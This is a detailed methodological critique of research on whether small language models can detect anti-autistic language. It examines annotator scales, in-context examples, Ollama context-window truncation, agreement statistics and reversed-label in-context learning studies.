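- The Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale (SATA) measures openly stated acceptance, by asking how far people agree with 16 statements such as that people with autism should have the opportunity to go to university.
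- The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) measures autistic traits with 50 statements about oneself, such as often noticing small sounds that others miss, and a score of 26 or more suggests that someone might be autistic.
- The Implicit Association Test (IAT) times people as they sort words with two keys, and takes it as a sign of unconscious bias if they are faster when "autism" shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words.

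The researchers combined SATA and IAT into one bias score. They put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and reversed the SATA, so that a higher number always meant more bias. If s is an annotator's rescaled SATA score and a the rescaled IAT score, the bias score and its standardised form are

b = ((1 − s) + a) / 2

z = (b − mean of b) / (standard deviation of b)

The table shows the groups and what Rizvi and colleagues put in the prompt to represent each.

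| Perspective | Annotators' scores | Persona in the prompt | Material in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | AQ of 38 or more | scored very high on the AQ | file of these annotators' labels |
| Non-autistic | AQ of 14 to 19 | scored very low on the AQ | file of these annotators' labels |
| Biased | z from 0.51 to 1.22 | scored very low on the SATA | file of these annotators' labels |
| Accepting | z from −1.66 to −0.55 | scored very high on the SATA | the SATA itself, with answers and an explanation |

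The scores don't fully support the names of the groups. The AQ is a screening questionnaire and cannot diagnose anyone. A z-score only compares an annotator with the other annotators, all of whom had volunteered for a project on anti-autistic language and attended an orientation on neurodiversity. The researchers describe them as notably accepting of autistic people. Someone who scores half a standard deviation above this group's average is "biased" compared with the other annotators, but perhaps not compared with the public. AUTALIC had only nine annotators, so each file also reflects very few people's judgement.

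This weakens one of the study's main findings, that the models reproduced biased annotators' labels better than those of autistic or accepting people. The comparison with accepting people has a second problem, because the prompt for that perspective contained a questionnaire, while the prompts for the other three contained labelled sentences. (The researchers mention a file from accepting annotators elsewhere, but their table of prompts does not include it.) A questionnaire answer saying that autistic people should be free to marry and study does not show a model how to label a Reddit post in which someone jokes about a relative. If a model followed the biased annotators more closely than the accepting ones, the reason may be that, of these two prompts, only the biased one contained labelled examples.

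### Errors in opposite directions

In the qualitative part of the study, Rizvi and colleagues write that the models' association of the medical model "with neutrality or positivity was so strong" that the models classified speech calling autism a "deficit" or "illness" as non-ableist, despite 58 examples in which people had labelled such speech anti-autistic. The researchers name no exceptions among the models here, but a little earlier they write only that the models "frequently" accepted sentences with stereotypes or medical-model language if these contained no obviously negative keyword.

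The sample behind this may have been small. Six of the annotators, who were also co-authors, studied 100 of the models' labels in detail, along with the explanations. The models produced about 68,000 labels if all four labelled every sentence under all eight conditions in the table. AUTALIC's search terms did not include "deficit" or "illness", so a sample of 100 labels would contain few sentences with those words unless the researchers deliberately selected them.

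The number 58 is a little puzzling because it is about 20% of 284. At the overall rate that Rizvi and colleagues report for AUTALIC, a set of 284 sentences would contain only about 28 flagged sentences of any sort. Perhaps one group of annotators flagged far more than the majority did, or perhaps the 58 is a total across several files, in which case no single prompt contained all of them. The researchers do not specify which file or files the examples came from.

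The 58 flagged "deficit" sentences don't show what the rest of the file contained. AUTALIC's instructions allowed people to use medical terms about themselves, so the file might also have held some clinical language labelled "not ableist". A careful reader could reconcile the two by noticing who was speaking. A small model might treat the labels as contradictory and fall back on its prior association, which would be more a failure to learn a subtle rule than a failure to drop a simple one.

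The models also made the opposite mistake. They often flagged "aspie" and "autie", which some autistic people use for themselves, even when the writers were plainly describing themselves. Many models consistently flagged "aspie" even though the human labels in the prompt indicated otherwise. The researchers do not give the number of such examples. Rizvi and colleagues report both errors again in a 2026 follow-up with newer models.

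If the models had only missed "deficit" sentences, they might have been flagging too little in general, and if they had only flagged "aspie", they might have been flagging too much. But they made both errors, which means that they ranked the sentences differently from the annotators and treated self-description as a stronger sign of ableism than clinical description. Raising or lowering the threshold for a flag therefore cannot correct both errors.

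Rizvi and colleagues attribute both errors to keyword matching, and the labels partly support this. Models almost always flagged sentences containing an explicit slur, even when the writer was quoting someone else to disagree. Mistral also accepted a sentence in which the writer claims to be "very low on the scale" and therefore "basically normal", on the grounds that it normalised neurotypes. The annotators considered it ableist because it treats being less autistic as being closer to normal.

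The models' explanations are weaker evidence for keyword matching, because the prompt limited them to fewer than five words. Gemma-2 gave "Figurative language, not harmful" for a line comparing conversation with neurotypical people to chess with an invisible colour, and the researchers count this as the only sign that any of the four models could recognise figurative language. The two autistic graduate students who wrote the human justifications apparently had no such limit. Four words are too few to discuss the speaker's identity, tone and likely effect on readers, so part of the contrast between the thoughtful human justifications and the models' superficial explanations comes from the instructions.

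### More flags, but no better agreement

The study reports two findings about the effect of the examples that are hard to reconcile. It states without qualification that the models classified "deficit" language as non-ableist despite the 58 examples. It also reports that some models' sensitivity in classifying such sentences rose and fell with the examples, without improving agreement with people. If the second finding is right, the examples did influence some answers about clinical language.

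Rizvi and colleagues define "sensitivity" as how often a model answers 1, whether or not the answer is right, although the term usually means recall. To compare models, they convert these rates and the agreement scores to z-scores, which hide the absolute sizes. A rise in z-score from 0 to 1 could mean that a model went from flagging 10% of sentences to flagging 40%, or only 11%.

An invented case shows how examples could increase flagging without improving agreement. Suppose that 10 of 100 sentences call autism a deficit, and people flag all 10. Another 10 use "aspie" for self-description, the remaining 80 are harmless in some other way, and people flag none of these 90. The table compares an invented model before and after it receives examples.

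| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Deficit" sentences flagged (of 10) | 2 | 4 |
| "Aspie" sentences flagged (of 10) | 6 | 10 |
| Other sentences flagged (of 80) | 0 | 8 |
| Cohen's kappa with people | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The invented model flags twice as many "deficit" sentences as before, but its agreement with people falls slightly because it now flags more sentences of every kind. The examples may have partly overridden its earlier associations, but a general increase in flagging is the more plausible explanation. The real models may or may not have behaved this way.

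It is also unclear which sentences the agreement scores cover. The researchers state that the 284 example sentences were not among the 2,121 that the models had to label. Yet they call the sets of 284 "test sets", and the caption of the agreement graph refers to 284 sentences. If the models had to label the same sentences that the prompt gave as examples, they could have copied the answers, and poor agreement would be a reason to doubt that the prompt included those answers.

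Chance variation also affects the labels. The researchers first ran the task with a third option, −1, for sentences that were unrelated or needed more context, and then again with only 0 and 1 and the sentences in a different order. Of 100 cases they examined, 20 received a different label or a different reason in the second run. DeepSeek first gave a 0 to a question about whether anyone had worked with "Magick" while autistic, then gave it a 1 in the second run, explaining that the question implied such work might be difficult. In the three-option run, DeepSeek sometimes made up labels, including 0.5 for "undecided" and 8 for "incorrect". Llama-3 once flagged a sentence as ableist while explaining that the sentence had nothing to do with autism.

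Some of this comes from the settings. Ollama, the program that ran the models, has a default temperature of 0.8, as Rizvi and colleagues note in their later work. At that setting, a model picks among the likely next words partly at random. A difference between two conditions therefore counts as an effect of the examples only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same condition, and the researchers do not report repeated runs. But randomness probably doesn't explain all of the results, because random errors would go in both directions, and the researchers describe models that kept accepting one kind of sentence and kept flagging another.

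### Missing rates and missing controls

The most useful figures would be the shares of "deficit" and "illness" sentences that each model accepted as non-ableist without examples and with them. Rizvi and colleagues report neither. If a model accepted 95% of such sentences without examples and 60% with them, the examples would have corrected more than a third of its wrong answers, a considerable effect for a small model. The published statement that the models classified such speech as non-ableist despite the examples would describe that result only loosely. It would be a fair description if the model accepted 95% both times.

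The study also tests only one number of examples, so it can't show whether adding more gradually moves the models towards the annotators' standard. Results for 5, 20 and 58 flagged sentences could show this. Given Pan and colleagues' results for small models, it would not be surprising if adding examples made no difference.

The third omission is a control for the labels. The researchers could have supplied the same 284 sentences with no labels, or with the labels swapped. The texts and layout might have had most of the effect, as in Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels. A file of 284 sentences about autism, some of them containing slurs, might raise or lower the number of sentences a model flags, whatever the labels were. If swapping the 58 labels had left the answers about "deficit" unchanged, that would have been good evidence that the models were ignoring the labels. If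 it had lowered the number of flags, that would have meant the models were using the labels, though not enough.

Without these figures, nobody can tell how strong the association was or how far the examples shifted it. This doesn't make the reported result implausible, and the researchers did see the outputs.

### How many of the 58 fitted into the prompt?

The models may also have failed simply because they never received most of the examples. A language model cannot open a file by itself, so a program has to paste the contents into the prompt, and the whole prompt has to fit into the context window. In their table of prompts, Rizvi and colleagues give the instruction as "using [FILENAME] as your guide". If the prompts had contained only a file name, the models would have received no labels. The researchers presumably did paste in the contents, since they describe these as in-context examples,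 and the prompt template in the 2026 follow-up has a marked place for them.

But the prompts may have been too long for the context window. The researchers used Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, with its default temperature and generation settings. They do not mention the size of the context window. An older version of Ollama's *FAQ* gives the default as 2,048 tokens, which users can raise with the num_ctx parameter. Version 0.6.7 doubled the default to 4,096 in spring 2025, as the developer tidely noted in *ollama* when updating another program to match. The paper came out soon afterwards, so the experiments probably ran under the older default.

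As a reply in the developers' forum thread *How to get CrewAI to properly use Ollama models* points out, this limit applies even to models that can handle far more. In another thread there, *OLLAMA and max_tokens etc*, a user posted a server log from December 2024 containing a warning that Ollama had cut a prompt from 2,527 tokens to 2,048. Someone who read only the model's answers would have had no reason to suspect that the prompt had been cut.

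Assume that each example takes 30 tokens, including its label. Then the full set needs

284 × 30 = 8,520 tokens

and a window of 2,048 tokens holds

2,048 / 30 ≈ 68 sentences

If the 58 flagged sentences were spread evenly through the file, about 14 of them would be among those 68 (58 × 68 / 284). This is a maximum, because the instructions, the sentence to classify and its neighbours also take up room.

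The 30-token figure is a guess, so the next table varies it. Each cell gives the number of examples that fit and, in brackets, how many of the 58 they would include.

| Context window | 15 tokens each | 30 tokens each | 60 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 136 (28) | 68 (14) | 34 (7) |
| 4,096 | 273 (56) | 136 (28) | 68 (14) |
| 8,192 | 284 (58) | 273 (56) | 136 (28) |

For all 284 examples to fit into 2,048 tokens, they would have to average 7 tokens each, or around five words, which is shorter than Reddit users' sentences tend to be. The true average may well be above 30 tokens, since AUTALIC's text has lost much of its punctuation and one "sentence" that Rizvi and colleagues print in their later work is about 250 words long. The prompts in the original AUTALIC experiment also included the neighbouring sentences, and if the example files did the same, each example would be two or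 three times as long.

Changing the setting might not have been enough for Llama-3. In the follow-up, the researchers list a maximum of 8,192 tokens for a variant of Llama-3 8B, slightly less than the estimated 8,520.

How much survived also depends on how the researchers arranged the prompt. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson on a training site for developers, Ollama drops the oldest messages first, without an error, until the rest fits. If the researchers sent the example file as one long message and the sentences to classify in later ones, Ollama would have dropped all 58 examples. If everything was in one message, Ollama would probably have cut text from near the beginning. The researchers describe appending the examples to the base prompt, so in that case the instructions would have been cut first. Yet the models mostly answered with a label and a short explanation,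 which suggests that the instructions reached them.

The same doubt applies to the accepting perspective. For that condition, the researchers supplied the original publication on the SATA, but a journal article of ordinary length would not fit into 2,048 or even 4,096 tokens. Three of the models had trouble reproducing accepting viewpoints, and they may have received only part of the article, or only the instruction to use it.

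All of this is inference, because Rizvi and colleagues do not state which context window they used and may have raised it without saying so. The 284 sentences may also be the total for all four files, or about 71 per file. Each file would then need some 2,130 tokens, and almost all of it would fit even under the old default. The changes in how often some models flagged sentences are weak evidence that at least some of the text in the files reached them, though the wording of the instruction or chance could also have caused the changes.

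What the 58-example result shows depends on how many of the examples were in the prompt. If all 58 were included and the models still accepted "deficit", the result is a serious failure of in-context learning, at least in models of this size. If 14 were included, it is a failure of an ordinary few-shot prompt, which is less surprising. If none were included, the experiment was a zero-shot test, and the result would be evidence that the prior association exists, but not evidence about whether examples can override it.

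Repeating the experiment properly would only require a larger num_ctx, a check of the server log and, for Llama-3, a slightly shorter file. Leaving the settings alone would not reproduce the original conditions, because the default in Ollama's *Context length* now depends on the computer's graphics memory and ranges from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. Identical code could therefore give the models every example on one machine and cut off half of them on another.

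## Two sets of 283 examples tested on eight models

In *Annotator Positionality as Signal* (May 2026), Rizvi and colleagues ran a similar test on eight newer models, all free to download. (In social research, "positionality" means how people's identity and experience shape their judgements.) The models labelled 2,120 AUTALIC sentences under several prompts. Some prompts included 283 examples with labels from autistic or non-autistic annotators, while others offered written guidance or a persona. On average, the models agreed with people less when given the examples than when given three short instructions. A different paper has since replaced this one at the same web address, so readers need the first version.

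The prompts with examples also lacked the instructions, so this result doesn't show whether the examples themselves made the models perform worse.

### Reference labels with weighted votes

Rizvi and colleagues argue that AUTALIC's majority labels under-represent people close to the autistic community. For the new study, they gave more weight to annotators with more autistic traits, more accepting attitudes and less implicit bias, using the AQ, SATA and IAT scores from their earlier work. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the IAT, so that a higher number always counted in the annotator's favour. The trust score of annotator i is the average of the three:

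Rᵢ = (AQᵢ + SATAᵢ + IATᵢ) / 3

Dividing by the average trust score of the annotator's team gives the weight:

Wᵢ = Rᵢ / (mean R of the team)

The score for a sentence is then the weighted average of its labels, where yᵢ is 1 for "ableist" and 0 otherwise:

ŷ = Σ Wᵢyᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

The weights were nearly equal, ranging from 0.881 for the least trusted annotator to 1.168 for the most trusted. They add up to 3 in a team of three, so one annotator would need a weight above 1.5 to outvote the other two. A sentence flagged by only one annotator scores that annotator's weight divided by 3, which is between 0.29 and 0.39. Since the cut-off is one half, the weighted label is always the same as the plain majority label.

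In the new study, about 13% of the sentences count as anti-autistic. This is roughly 276 of 2,120, more than the 242 that the majority flagged in the full set of 2,400. Perhaps the researchers used a lower cut-off. Or they may have dropped the "needs more context" labels instead of merging them with "not ableist", which would leave some sentences with only two votes and let the weights break any ties. Whatever the reason, the new reference labels are stricter than the old ones, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

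The trust score also treats autistic traits as a sign of reliability, although the AQ has questions about things like noticing small sounds and none about ableism. It is reasonable to argue that the people whom the language concerns should have more say in what counts as ableist, but their AQ scores can't show that they apply that standard more accurately.

### What each prompt contained

*Algorithmic Fragility* reprints the seven prompts the researchers used. One asks for a rewritten sentence. The other six ask for a label of 0 or 1 with a brief explanation, and supply the neighbouring sentences for context.

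The instructions-only prompt tells the model to view autism as a valid difference and to avoid viewing it as a "tragedy, disease, or deficit to be cured". It also warns about bias within the disabled community, giving the example of "Aspie supremacy", the belief that people with Asperger's are intellectually superior to other autistic people. (The prompt attributes this superiority to people with "low-functioning autism" as well, presumably a slip for "high-functioning".)

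The step-by-step prompt instead contains a checklist. The model should work out whether the speaker is an insider or an outsider, look for sarcasm and reclaimed terms such as "Aspie", and check whether a slur attacks someone or is only being discussed. Finally, it should consider whether the sentence causes harm, regardless of what the speaker intended.

The two prompts with examples omit the instructions and the checklist. Each contains one line stating the task, an introduction to "some examples of sentences and their desired labels", and either set A, with autistic annotators' labels, or set B, with non-autistic annotators' labels. The two persona prompts have no guidance or examples. They tell the model that it is "an autistic person" or "a person with autism" who has to identify any ableism in the sentences.

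| Prompt | Guidance on how to judge | Labelled examples | Mean kappa with reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | autism is a difference, not a deficit; beware of "Aspie supremacy" | none | 0.155 |
| Step-by-step | check speaker, keywords and harm | none | 0.161 |
| Examples, set A | none | 283, from autistic annotators | 0.103 |
| Examples, set B | none | 283, from non-autistic annotators | 0.099 |
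| Personas | none | none | about the same as with examples |

The step-by-step prompt scored only 0.006 higher than the plain instructions, too little to count as an improvement. It was also a weak test of reasoning, because every prompt asked for a brief explanation and this one differed mainly in its checklist. The small gain is consistent with *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024), which found that models asked to reason step by step on emotion and morality tasks produced ready-made reasoning that the evidence in the prompt hardly changed.

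It is more surprising that the two kinds of guidance did equally well, because they give quite different hints about the word "Aspie". It appears in the instructions only as part of a prejudice, but in the checklist as a term that people may have reclaimed. A model that followed these hints should classify sentences containing "aspie" differently under the two prompts. Such sentences are a small part of AUTALIC, so an average over 2,120 sentences could easily hide the difference.

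### Worse than flagging everything?

With set A the models' mean F1 was 0.215, and with set B it was 0.211. Since 13% of the sentences count as anti-autistic, a program that flagged every sentence would do slightly better:

F1 = 2 × 0.13 × 1 / (0.13 + 1) ≈ 0.23

This baseline is higher than one might expect because flagging more sentences raises F1, even when they are chosen at random. If a program flags a share q of all sentences at random and people flag a share p, the program's precision is about p and its recall about q, so its F1 is about 2pq / (p + q), which rises with q. A program with no information therefore gets its best score by flagging everything, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves.

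However, the comparison makes the models look worse than they are. Flagging everything gives a kappa of 0, while the models scored about 0.10. An invented example shows how both results can hold. People flag 130 of 1,000 sentences, and a model flags 120, of which 27 are right. Its F1 is 0.216 and its kappa is 0.104, both close to the averages for set A. Picking 120 sentences at random would get only about 16 right, so the model has some ability to identify sentences people object to. It would still be useless to a forum, because 93 of its 120 flags are wrong and it misses 103 of the 130 sentences that people flagged.

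The same example helps show which F1 the researchers report, a question the AUTALIC paper left open. The invented model's macro-F1 would be about 0.55, so a mean F1 of 0.215 beside a mean kappa of 0.103 makes sense only as the score for the flagged class. The 2026 scores are therefore easier to interpret than the earlier ones.

The eight models also responded very differently to the examples, which the averages don't show. F1 rose for Mistral NeMo and Gemma 3, though for Gemma 3 only with set A, and fell steeply for StarlingLM. Model size does not explain the pattern, because StarlingLM, with 7 billion parameters, is between the two in size (Gemma 3 has 4 billion and Mistral NeMo 12 billion).

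The evidence that examples seldom helped these models is stronger than the evidence that examples harmed them. With only eight models, one bad result can change the average a lot. Mean kappa was 0.052 lower with set A than with the instructions, a total of about 0.42 across the eight models, and a collapse in one model could account for a good part of that total. The number of models that did worse is not decisive either. At most six of the eight had a lower F1 with set A, and if each model had been equally likely to rise or fall, six or more would have fallen about 14% of the time by chance.

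### How well people agree with one another

Kappa among the autistic annotators was 0.208. The models reached about three quarters of that figure with the instructions or the checklist, and about half with examples.

This comparison slightly favours the models. A reference label combines three people's judgements, which evens out some of their individual quirks, so it should be easier to agree with than any one person's judgement. Even so, 0.155 looks less poor beside 0.208, as DeepSeek's score looked less poor beside the agreement among AUTALIC's annotators.

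In *Algorithmic Fragility*, Rizvi and colleagues had two autistic adults label 100 randomly selected AUTALIC sentences, and the two gave conflicting labels to 52 of them. When a sentence was ambiguous, they sometimes considered several readings without settling on a label. The researchers criticise the models for choosing a label in such cases, but the prompts allowed only a 0 or a 1.

These results come from fairly small models. A larger model might do considerably better with the same prompts, since the disabled readers in the study by Smith and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o's annotations as often as with people's.

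### Separating the examples from the missing instructions

The instructions-only prompt used by Rizvi and colleagues includes an instruction not to view autism as a deficit, which comes close to stating the rule that the examples were supposed to teach. Their prompt with examples leaves out that instruction and adds 283 labelled sentences, so the fall in kappa from 0.155 to 0.103 is the combined effect of both changes. The examples may still have helped: if removing the instructions lowered kappa by 0.08, for instance, the examples would have raised it by about 0.03.

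A complete experiment would have four prompts: one with neither instructions nor examples, one with instructions alone, one with examples alone, and one with both. The study has the instructions-only and examples-only prompts but not the one that combines them. Someone setting up a moderation tool would most likely use the combination, since they have no reason to leave out the rule when giving examples of it.

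The persona prompts come closest to having neither examples nor guidance, and they scored about the same as the prompts with examples. This comparison is more informative than the one with the instructions, and it suggests that 283 examples added roughly nothing to a bare request, while a few lines of guidance raised kappa by about 0.05. The step-by-step prompt also lacked the "not a deficit" instruction but did as well as the prompt that had it, so the benefit apparently came from having some guidance on how to judge, and that instruction was not essential.

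Adding a persona can raise or lower a model's agreement with human raters, though. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five open models how a person with certain characteristics would rate a text, and tried every combination of the characteristics recorded for the human raters. On toxicity, four of the five models agreed with the human raters more under their best combination than with no persona. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323. On politeness, four of the five did best with no persona, and adding the rater's race lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 0.244 to 0.101.

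Some of the gains on toxicity may be due to chance, because eight characteristics make 255 combinations and the best of so many will tend to score well. None of the characteristics was autism or any other disability. But the results show that a persona can shift kappa by 0.05 or more in either direction, which is as large as the gap here. If the autistic personas raised the models' scores, a prompt with no persona or examples would have scored below 0.10, and the examples would have helped; if the personas lowered the scores, the examples did some harm.

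The wording of the question also changed. The prompts with examples use the term "anti-autistic", whereas the persona prompts use "ableist toward autistic people" or "toward people with autism". In the original AUTALIC experiment, this kind of rewording affected scores more than the orientation text did. Telling a model that its job is to identify "any ableism" may also make it more likely to label sentences ableist.

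Removing the instructions may have especially hurt the performance of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one of the models in the group's 2026 experiments. OpenAI trained this model to label content by reasoning from a policy that the user provides, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). The instructions and the checklist are both short policies, but given a list of labelled sentences instead, the model would have to infer the policy before reasoning from it.

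Finally, 283 examples add thousands of words of Reddit posts to the prompt, which could affect a small model's answers whatever the labels are. The examples may also not all have fitted into the context window, since the researchers again ran the models through Ollama.

### Why the two sets scored alike

Mean kappa differed by only 0.004 between the autistic and the non-autistic annotators' examples. The models may have ignored the labels, as one might expect from Min and colleagues' results with random labels, or the two sets may have had nearly the same labels. Rizvi and colleagues do not state how many labels differ, so it is not possible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

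A rough calculation suggests that the overlap was large. *Algorithmic Fragility* describes a single pool of 283 example sentences, so assume that both groups labelled the same sentences and that each group flagged 13% of them. If κ is the agreement between the two groups and p the share that each flags, then the share of labels that differ is

(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

| Kappa between the two groups | Labels that differ | Identical labels |
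|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than chance) | 64 | 219 |
| 0.208 (as among the autistic annotators) | 51 | 232 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 251 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 270 |

Even if the two groups' judgements were independent, more than three quarters of their labels would match, because most sentences are harmless and both groups would leave them unflagged. So even a model that used every label would have received two very similar prompts.

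The overlap may be even larger. The ground truth in *Beyond Keywords* also consisted of 283 sentences, and Rizvi and colleagues kept only those on which two autistic graduate students fully agreed. If the follow-up reused those sentences, its examples are mostly clear cases, on which autistic and non-autistic annotators probably differ less than on ambiguous ones.

If about 13% of the sentences in each set were flagged, each set would contain about 37 examples of ableism of all kinds, fewer than the 58 examples of "deficit" and "illness" language alone in the 2025 study. The follow-up does not repeat the figure of 58 or give an equivalent. Its 283 is the total number of labelled sentences, and the corresponding total in 2025 was 284, so the follow-up is not the same experiment with nearly five times as many examples.

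Gemma 3 improved only with set A, which may mean that at least one model responded to whose labels it received. However, *Algorithmic Fragility* lists Gemma 3 among the models that ran at a temperature of 1, the most random setting used, so the difference might disappear in a second run. A better test would identify what the sentences that the two groups labelled differently have in common, then check whether the models' answers to new sentences of that kind changed between set A and set B. If the groups differed mainly over clinical terms, this would be close to a direct test of whether labelled examples can override what a model already associates with those terms.

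### Reclaimed terms and deficit framing again

Rizvi and colleagues also examined 92 of the models' outputs in detail and found the same two opposite errors as in 2025. The models flagged reclaimed terms in 68% of the instances where autistic annotators had not, and they accepted deficit framings as long as the sentence contained no plainly negative words.

Both errors also appeared in a newer group of models, so they are less likely to be peculiar to the four models of the earlier study. The exact percentages are less certain. The 68% applies only to outputs about reclaimed terms, and there must be fewer than 92 of those. If there were 25, for example, 68% would be 17 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. Some of the outputs also came from models outside the main eight. Split evenly among six prompts, 92 outputs would be about 15 each, too few to show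 whether the examples reduced either error. It would be particularly useful to know how often models flagged "aspie" under the step-by-step prompt, which told them that the word might be a reclaimed term.

Medical framing appeared in about 16 of the 92 explanations (17%). If those explanations were selected at random, the rate among all outputs might be anywhere from 11% to 26%. An explanation in medical terms suggests a prior association, because the model produced those terms itself. It doesn't prove that the association led to the label, since the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer.

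*Algorithmic Fragility* also provides some evidence that models can recognise deficit framing. Rizvi and colleagues used three larger reasoning models (14 to 32 billion parameters) to identify recurring themes in the sentences and in the smaller models' explanations. All three identified deficit framing as a main theme of the explanations, and they found it in 40% to 60% of the anti-autistic sentences. Their joint list of categories includes one for clinical language that sets autistic people apart, with "autism is a disorder requiring ABA therapy" as its example. One of the three, Magistral, created a separate category for explanations in which a smaller model itself treated autism as a deficit.

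Rizvi and colleagues caution that these models may share the biases they were supposed to detect. The instructions also told the models to reflect on the medical-model and neurodiversity perspectives before they began. Still, the exercise suggests that models of this size can find deficit framing when asked to describe how a text portrays autism. The smaller models had to decide whether a text was anti-autistic, which requires judging the framing objectionable as well as noticing it.

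Some mistakes had nothing to do with clinical vocabulary. In one target sentence, the writer wonders why autistic people get angry when others use the word light-heartedly. In the next sentence, the writer jokingly threatens to rotate people's bones by 90 degrees if they post another poll. Gemma 3 described the text as "extremely violent and threatening language". It took the joke literally and judged the neighbouring sentence instead of the target. SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million parameters, described a sentence about Autism Speaks as an extreme case of anti-Semitism. Better examples about "deficit" would not correct errors like these, which lower kappa under every prompt.

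## Reversed labels and model size

Reversing the labels is the clearest test of whether examples override a model's existing associations. Experimenters usually score the model's answers about new texts against the original labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples gets most answers wrong. A score below chance, which is 50% in a two-label task, therefore indicates override.

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 film reviews correctly when the examples in its prompt have correct labels. If the experimenter reverses every example label and the model reverses all its answers to match, its 80 right answers become wrong and its 20 wrong answers become right, so it scores 20%. If its answers don't change, it still scores 80%.

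Most models do something in between. Suppose a model's normal accuracy is a, and it follows the reversal on a share f of the texts, which are no easier or harder than the rest. Its score is then

(1 − f) × a + f × (1 − a) = a − f(2a − 1)

| Share of texts on which the model follows the reversal | Score if normal accuracy is 80% | Score if normal accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
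| 75% | 35% | 50% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

A score of 50% can therefore mean that the model followed the reversed labels some of the time or that it was guessing. The last column shows that the test is useful only for tasks the model can already do.

Experimenters usually reverse a growing share of the labels. When they have reversed half, the labels contain no information, as in Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels. A model that always followed whichever rule most of the labels fit would score 80% up to that point and 20% beyond it, but real models' scores change more gradually.

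The examples should also include equal numbers of each label, because small models tend to repeat whichever label is most common. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", and then asked about descriptions of dogs. No model got more than 12% right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In a reversed-label test, this copying could be mistaken for override. It also shows that small models don't ignore the labels in a prompt, even if they use them poorly.

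### The largest models of 2023 fell below chance

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran the reversed-label test on five model families that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The six two-label tasks covered sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in financial news, hate speech, subjective versus objective sentences, duplicate questions, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and each model answered 100 test questions per task.

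With normal labels, larger models did better. As the researchers reversed more labels, the small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often remained above 50% even when every label was wrong. The GPT-3 models fell only to chance. The score of text-davinci-002, the most advanced InstructGPT model they tested, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so by the formula above it followed the examples on about 84% of the texts.

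Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior associations emerges as models get larger. This was surprising because larger models might be expected to have stronger associations that are harder to override. But the evidence that size itself matters is less clear than the conclusion suggests. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion parameters, but the researchers counted it as "small" because it behaved like the small ones, which makes the rule partly true by definition. With normal labels, that model also scored only at chance on duplicate questions and sentence inference, so the test could not have detected override on those two tasks, and including them pulls the model's average towards 50%.

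PaLM provides the best comparison because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. With every label reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%.

The results also depended on the task. When models classified sentences as subjective or objective, even small models' scores dropped as the labels changed, and Wei and colleagues could not explain why. Perhaps the models already associate those sentences only weakly with the words "subjective" and "objective". On hate speech, the task closest to detecting ableism, many of the model families followed the usual pattern, in which large models changed their answers much more than small ones.

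A comparison with arbitrary labels helps to explain the failures. The mid-sized model text-curie-001 gave the answer the examples called for on 94% of film reviews when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but on only about 20% when the labels were "positive" and "negative", swapped. It could evidently learn a new pairing from the prompt, but not one that contradicted the ordinary meaning of the label words. Pan and colleagues' experiments with arbitrary symbols are therefore limited evidence about override, because a model can do well on them and still fail when the labels have a familiar meaning.

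### Instruction tuning weakened the effect

Instruction tuning is further training on tasks written as instructions, and it helps turn a model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning. When Wei and colleagues reversed every label, no version of Flan-PaLM scored below chance.

Yet instruction tuning improved performance with arbitrary labels. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The researchers infer that instruction tuning made the models better at learning new pairings but increased their reliance on familiar meanings even more.

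This matters for the autism studies because models that label a sentence and explain the label on request have normally had instruction tuning. Instruction tuning doesn't make override impossible, though, since OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and it followed reversed labels most of the time. The effect may depend on the kind of instruction tuning, and other kinds of training can make models follow examples more closely.

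### A mathematical account of the size difference

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, suggest, as an explanation, that small models use only the most important features of the text, while large ones use more features and therefore take in more noise. They prove versions of this for two highly simplified models.

In one of them, each input is a list of numbers and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers. The size of the model is its rank r, the number of directions in the data that it can use. Shi and colleagues show that the best model of rank r keeps the r directions along which the inputs vary most and discards the rest. After long training, its error on a prompt with M examples is approximately

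‖ξ‖² + (1/M) × [(r + 1)‖s‖² + r‖ξ‖² + rσ²]

Here s is the part of the true rule that lies within the r directions, ξ is the part outside them, and σ² is the amount of random error in the example labels. The norms weight each direction by how much the inputs vary along it. A larger r shrinks ξ because it leaves less of the rule outside the model's reach, but it also increases the effect of the label error.

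If a small model already covers the whole rule, extra capacity only does harm. A model with r′ directions instead of r then has an additional error of about

((r′ − r) / M) × (‖s‖² + σ²)

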